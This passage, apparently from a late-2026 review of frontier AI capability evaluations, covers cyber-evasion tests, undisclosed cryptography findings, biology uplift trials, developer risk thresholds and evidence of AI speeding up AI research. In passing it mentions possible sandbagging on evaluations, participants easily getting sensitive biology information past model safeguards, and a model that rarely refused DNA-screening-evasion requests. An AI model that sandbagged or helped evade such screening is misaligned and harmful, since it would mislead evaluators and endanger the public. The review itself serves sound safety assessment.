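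The closest substitute is Irregular's set of short exercises in evading detection. Astra averaged 52% on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. Between these two models, the average rose from 85 to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94 to 100% in simulated network attacks. Evasion may therefore be a weak point that didn't improve with the other two skills. But Irregular had only 22 exercises across all three areas, and avoiding detection in a short exercise is different from evading a team that is actively looking for an intruder.

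None of the 2026 results from AISI, Irregular, OpenAI or Anthropic appears to include human defenders who respond during the attack. The July break-in at Hugging Face targeted a real company, but a single incident doesn't give a success rate or show how the models would have done against a company that was expecting them.

The tests also fall well short of the disasters that worry developers most. OpenAI plans its safeguards around scenarios such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The closest test, Cooling Tower, is only a seven-step simulation. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first, whereas in AISI's two earlier networks the attacker already has access.

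### Would the tests have revealed the December cryptography findings?

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before publishing, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Even so, both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

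Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026).

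The published cyber tests would almost certainly have missed a model's ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and similar tests cover software bugs, and a model earns credit when it makes a program crash or run an attacker's code. A weakness in an encryption algorithm is a mathematical flaw, which can exist even if every program that uses the algorithm has no bugs. Some capture-the-flag exercises do involve cryptography, but their authors plant the weakness and already know the solution.

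Mathematics results gave a better hint. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had helped solve long-standing open problems. A model with that record might well find something new in cryptography, but the score couldn't show whether any algorithms were at risk, or which ones.

The December findings don't contradict Anthropic's September statements about novel offensive capability, because those statements concerned released models. But the findings show how narrow such a statement can be if it rests mainly on tests of software exploitation. OpenAI's Critical threshold has a similar gap, because both of its conditions describe attacks on systems. A mathematical weakness that nobody has yet turned into an attack meets neither condition.

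This ability is hard to test because a failure would be hard to interpret. If a model spends a month on an encryption algorithm and finds nothing, the algorithm may be sound. Evaluators could instead design algorithms with hidden weaknesses, or use real ones that people broke after the model's training data ended, much as OpenAI did with recent V8 flaws. A failure would then be evidence of inability, because the weakness is known to exist. But both tests would measure whether a model can find weaknesses that people already know about, and the December discoveries were new to the experts.

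## Where do models begin to fail at biological and chemical weapons tasks?

The leading models of late 2026 far outscore experts on written questions about virology. They begin to fail when a project needs original ideas and sound scientific judgement, where expert testers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found them weak. It is much less clear whether they could enable a novice to complete the laboratory work for a known weapon. The largest public trial used models from mid-2025, and too few participants finished the work to give a firm answer.

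### What evaluators test instead of the real thing

Evaluators can't test a model by having it make a biological or chemical weapon, because making one would be a crime and could cause the disaster that the test is meant to prevent. Cyberattack tests avoid this problem because a model can attack a simulated company network without hurting anyone. A language model also can't do physical work, so in most scenarios a person does it, and the point where the model begins to fail depends on that person's skill as well as on the model and the test protocol.

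Evaluators use three main substitutes. Knowledge tests consist of difficult questions about laboratory work. In planning tasks, the model writes a long design or a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), which experts or another model grade. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model than without it, often on harmless work that requires similar skills.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Because a plan can look right to a grader and still fail in practice, AISI also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. By this measure, models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

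Scores also depend on how realistic the questions are. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an existing set of biology research tasks, asks for open-ended answers and often makes the model find or read the relevant files itself. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46% lower than on the original. Some of that drop probably comes from removing lucky guesses, but a model that needs the right answer listed among the options is less useful in practice.

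### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the test came out in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

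The experts averaged about 22%, mostly because of the format. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true ones. Someone with an independent 78% chance of judging each of six statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

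Scores are now around 60%. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, which is roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got almost the same result on a new version of the test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. SecureBio left out questions that the model refused. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on one and worse on two.

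Differences of a few points mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) doesn't locate a capability boundary, because its questions don't form a scale from simple laboratory work to a working weapon. In 2025, it gave useful early evidence that models had knowledge that people previously had to get from a virologist. The leading models now all score more than twice the expert average, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would enable a novice to complete the laboratory work.

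### Why expert-level answers may not be enough for a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) suggests several reasons why a model that scores well on tests might not help a beginner. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Laboratory work also relies on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep samples sterile or recognise healthy cells, which people learn more easily by watching than by reading. In the paper's trial, participants with access to the best models of the time rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

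Anthropic's testers noticed a similar problem with Mythos 5.1. Its mistakes included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Uplift could therefore grow as novices learn to use a model better, even if the model stays the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Developers' thresholds usually refer to people with such training, so trials with complete beginners may understate the uplift that matters.

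### What the uplift trials found

Three studies from 2025 and 2026, including the two that CSIS cites, compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet.

| Study | Participants | Work | Effect of having models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing a virology protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 2.8–7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63–6.87 |
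| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 0.79 times the chance of finishing the core work | 0.24–2.62 |

AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, which can make an effect look larger than a ratio of probabilities would. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the other group had written one, or 2.7 times as many.

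In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people spent up to 13 hours on a task and could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

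The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. The other 47 did programming tasks, usually one each. A few participants found some of the public test questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but the result applies to answering questions and writing code, not to laboratory work.

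Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

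The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without access (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

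Models also helped people get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were least reliable on the DNA task, where they often suggested the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones.

### How to read the laboratory result

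The interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models either greatly reducing success or greatly increasing it. The lack of a statistically significant result is therefore not evidence that models make no difference. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The ratio of those rates, 2.15, is inside the interval, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. It does rule out a completion rate near 40% for the model group under these conditions, because the 95% upper limit for that group is about 13%.

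So few people in either group finished that a difference between the groups was hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

After seeing the main result, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

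For a safety decision, the top of the interval, a ratio of 2.62, matters more than statistical significance. If the internet group's completion rate is right, that ratio would mean that about 17 in 100 novices finish the core tasks instead of about 7. To rule out uplift of that size, a developer would need a larger trial or easier tasks that more people complete.

The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Real completion rates would almost certainly be lower both with and without a model, but the trial can't show how the ratio between the two rates would change.

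Participants in the trial mostly relied on models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. The results were published six months after the trial ended, and by December 2026 the models were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that hindered participants on the DNA task, but no published laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of late 2026.

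### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic sets two thresholds for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole process without recruiting one.

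In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. The main text of the system card is more cautious than its summary. There, Anthropic explains that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as CB-1 and that Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable, but that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold.

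The public evidence for CB-1 comes mostly from planning and knowledge tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable, and it far exceeded the expert average on the VCT. It met every criterion for only one of ten targets on a test of designing genetic material that gets past suppliers' safety checks. Anthropic doubts that this test shows whether the designs would work in practice and plans to retire it. None of these results shows a person with basic training completing the physical work, so treating the model as CB-1 is a sensible precaution.

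In June 2026, Anthropic was already treating Mythos 5 as though it had crossed the threshold for helping with chemical or biological weapons, although a news item carried by Webull describes the company as "now" taking this position in its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report replaced simpler statements of the thresholds with more specific definitions. Ratings made before and after August may therefore be based on slightly different definitions.

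### Why Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2

The automated test results alone would not have justified placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In one test, the model uses unpublished data to predict how genetic sequences behave and to design sequences, and its performance is compared with that of 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of them on design and 90% on prediction. Anthropic regards such tests as early warnings because a model would need these skills, along with many others, to replace a leading specialist.

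The decision depended mainly on the judgment of people who worked with the model. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

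The testers found four weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely had original ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted weak plans too readily and missed how errors build up over a long project.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found.
- It gave estimates with too much confidence and ignored practical limits, such as a small laboratory or staff.

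Better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of these problems, but the lack of ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained.

In an exercise with contrasting results, Anthropic and a partner formed five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

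This comes close to what CB-2 describes, since the model helped generalists make up for missing specialist knowledge. But the exercise had only five teams, which produced plans rather than working results, and the specialists were not necessarily among the world's best. The specialists also noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed. The exercise is good evidence that models can replace some specialist knowledge in planning, but weak evidence that they can replace a leading weapons scientist.

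The results are also in doubt because the testers used an earlier version of the model, without safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version had the same weaknesses but more pronounced, which would make the released model look less capable than it is. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the released model but says the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

A model can also be dangerous without reaching CB-2. Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than weaker models have. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that developers should set warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model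 has reduced. Such levels would suit the evidence better, because most of these tests measure progress on a single obstacle.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of another planning exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

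Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. The criticism is fair, because without a score fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell how close Mythos 5.2 came to the threshold. A later model could also cross it through a series of modest improvements without any one result standing out.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's two levels also separate known threats from new ones. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

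OpenAI's Critical threshold differs slightly from Anthropic's CB-2. A model could meet OpenAI's first condition by giving an expert crucial help, whereas CB-2 requires the model to replace the expert. OpenAI's second condition covers automated laboratories, which aren't in the CB-2 definition.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* records the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which participants in the laboratory trial could use from August. The trial doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because it couldn't rule out a meaningful benefit and most of the work took place before GPT-5 was released.

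The GPT-6.2 system card divides tests into those OpenAI uses for High, those it uses for Critical, and those that are only informational. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is about a different model, but it gives an idea of what such tests involve. Four of its tests cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge, which are most relevant to High. Another four involve predicting how proteins, viruses and other biological systems behave, which is closer to the research ability that Critical describes.

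OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High but not Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that results were slightly worse than before on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubts that either model is Critical but is not certain, partly because of the risk of sandbagging.

The informational tests are meant to measure abilities that ordinary question sets miss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have memorised them. In another test, the model proposes new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and originality.

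A third test comes closest to Critical's second condition. GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including designing the experiment, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. Nobody gave it further guidance once a run began. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would cause concern, so the test can track progress but can't show whether a model has reached the threshold.

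OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to test whether a version without safeguards would suggest new biological threats when given simple, open-ended prompts. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything original. Anthropic's testers saw the same weakness in Mythos 5.1, so the finding is less likely to be a product of one company's methods. But OpenAI's prompts resembled those of someone without specialist knowledge who was just starting to look for ideas. An expert who already had ideas and used the model to develop them would not need it to be original.

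Refusals could easily have distorted these measurements. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without external filters, and it refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading safety checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version, with the same underlying model, that refused every request in the test.

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Anthropic's automated tests in this area all concern biology, as do the eight that OpenAI lists for GPT-Rosalind-6. AISI has a set of chemistry questions on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48%, and by late 2025 the best models had scored higher. But for Mythos 5.1, the published evidence on chemistry consists largely of expert ratings, which ranged from no useful help to the equivalent of a knowledgeable specialist.

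## Where do models begin to fail at AI research and autonomous operation?

The leading models of late 2026 usually match or beat skilled people at programming and optimisation tasks that a program can score. They begin to fail at AI research when nobody can check the work quickly, such as when designing a useful experiment or judging an argument. It is harder to tell how much of a company's research they could do without people, because the companies hold the best evidence and outsiders see only part of it.

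### METR's longer tasks

METR's older suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original study.

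METR still measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, but Newsroom America describes the human times for the new, much longer tasks as estimates. If these estimates were systematically wrong by a factor of 2.3, the spread ErnestScribbler found between people, a reported horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size equals only a little over four months of progress.

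A rough check on the doubling time gives a similar answer. The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

A more recent starting point gives a different result. Using the old suite, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. Even six months of growth at METR's rate would have taken the leading horizon to about 50 hours by September, well above 27 hours. Progress may have slowed, but the change of tasks is a more likely explanation, because METR had called its measurements at that level unstable. Horizons from the old and new suites therefore need some adjustment before they can be plotted on the same trend line.

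A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need to do a task, not how long a model can run a project by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires each task to be a coherent piece of work. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of a model could divide them up.

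A pass mark is somewhat arbitrary for optimisation work, because there is always a slightly better answer. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon" instead, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Suppose agents could reach a 4% improvement for $2,000 but then made no more progress. People would need about $10,000 to reach 4%, so the expenditure horizon would be about $10,000, with agents the better choice below that budget and people above it.

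### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This shows a limit on what the models could contribute to METR's own work. Whether they are worse than people at this task depends on how well people would do with the same instructions and time, and METR's staff might reject most proposals from outside engineers too.

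In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This appears to be Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset on which METR (2026) had tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique's strength, correctness and clarity, how central its target was and how much of it was irrelevant, then gave it an overall rating from 0 to 1. The premise is that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the philosophical question.

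One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. But Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness. The raters much preferred a critique that found the hidden moral claim in the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones.

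The main scoring method compares how a model and a human rater rank critiques of the same text. The model's error is averaged over all pairs of critiques, and only pairs in the wrong order add to it, each by the difference between the two human ratings. If the human ratings are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and the model swaps only the last two, its error is 0.3 divided by three pairs, or 0.1.

A low error doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. Most critiques by models are weak and most long ones by the researchers are strong, so Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well by recognising the writing style. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. Emery Cooper made 946 of the 1,458, and the published ranking of models uses Cooper's ratings as the standard. If METR's human comparison came from the same small group, the raters' agreement may partly reflect shared training and long discussions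 of the scoring rules.

Cooper and colleagues found that models that were stronger overall also judged arguments better, although extra reasoning before answering didn't usually help. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models may therefore lag in judgement rather than be unable to acquire it.

### Do models really do worse without quick feedback?

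Models may lag at judgement because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and research judgement is slow to score. A training script that runs for ten minutes can produce 144 scores a day, while a research direction that takes six months to test produces two a year, and people may still disagree about whether it succeeded.

Two tasks are far too few to establish this as a general rule. Even if METR had picked them at random from all the AI research work that requires judgement, models could match people on up to 78% of that work (the 95% upper confidence limit after no successes in two tasks). The tasks also differ from programming in subject matter and in the amount of relevant training data, and either difference could explain the results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks but thought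 a full understanding would take much more work.

Tests in a different science, using different methods from METR's, make the claim more convincing. Biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it rarely had original ideas and accepted weak plans too readily, and OpenAI's outside experts found a similar lack of originality in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evaluators could test the explanation more directly by changing only the feedback on a task. For example, they could show one group of agents the score after every change to a training script and hide it from another group, then do the same with people. If hiding the score hurt models much more than people, the lack of feedback would be the likely cause. To test research judgement itself, they could give a model the main question of an unpublished paper and ask the researchers who wrote it to grade the model's answer as they would a conference submission.

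### Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

A company's research can speed up long before AI does all of it, and task scores don't show by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team also reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing used for training, staff numbers, employee surveys and data on how staff used AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens.

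METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
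|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

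A jump can also look like an acceleration. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in the rate, but not against this combination. The difference matters because a bigger model can cause a single jump, while we would expect a lasting rise in the rate if AI were doing more and more of the research.

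METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, an overall rate of 1.9 means that AI alone has raised progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. With the 1.4 estimate, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3 times the earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the 1.7 figure and calculate that it is five months ahead of their earlier scenario, "AI 2027".

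The 80% is the hardest figure for outsiders to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR was still free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not settle the matter.

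### How much faster are the researchers?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling a company's rate of progress would take much more than doubling its researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

Models improve because developers use more computing for training and because researchers find ways to use it better. If each source used to supply half the progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing too. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

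progress in methods = √(labour × computing for experiments).

Without extra computing power for experiments, doubling the progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, with a weight of 0.5 each. Under that assumption, labour has to grow about sixfold for methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast. If labour had a weight of 0.7, it would have to grow only 3.7-fold, and with a weight of 0.3, about 21-fold.

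Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key areas. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research also doubted a later and much lower figure, considering it very unlikely that AI assistance was worth four hours of work for every hour staff put in.

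Code output is a more objective, though indirect, measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon study, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

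METR has also begun to run experiments. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because Opus 4.6 is already a capable model, the gain over working without AI could be much larger. However, the pilot used a single task with a clear score, which is the kind of work where models do best.

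### What Google DeepMind found

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

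In about 88% of code changes at DeepMind, a person still steered the work or contributed to it. This puts the boundary for fully independent work well below what benchmarks suggest, as Naam also argues from Google's and OpenAI's internal data. But the 88% may overstate how often models fail, because people may step in out of habit or because company rules require it, and some of those changes might have succeeded without them. On the other hand, the remaining 12% may be mostly small changes.

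DeepMind and Anthropic could both be right about themselves, since they use different measures and may use AI differently. DeepMind's position may also be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said a major factor in recent gains was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors.

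### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated research?

Anthropic's current threshold is about acceleration, not about whether a model can replace its researchers. In Cotra's summary of the policy that took effect in July 2026, a model reaches it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
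- AI's automation of the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

This addresses a gap in Anthropic's argument that METR pointed out in May. The argument had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

The tests METR runs before each release provide only part of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days, including Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. For Claude Opus 5.5, it used five tasks to consider whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research while the company developed the model, and whether using the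 model would do so now. METR didn't set out to check either model against Anthropic's threshold.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it. Mowshowitz accepted the company's decision on biological weapons for the same model but objected strongly to this one, because METR had estimated only days earlier an acceleration of about 1.9 times.

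The AECI data can't show whether the first condition is met, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2. METR also used the average rate over 19 months as its baseline, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference was 20% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

The wording of the policy helps the critics, however, because it requires only that the company expects a doubling and that AI is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If Anthropic accepts that finding and an estimate close to 2, it is hard to see why it wouldn't expect to reach 2 soon.

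### OpenAI's levels for self-improvement

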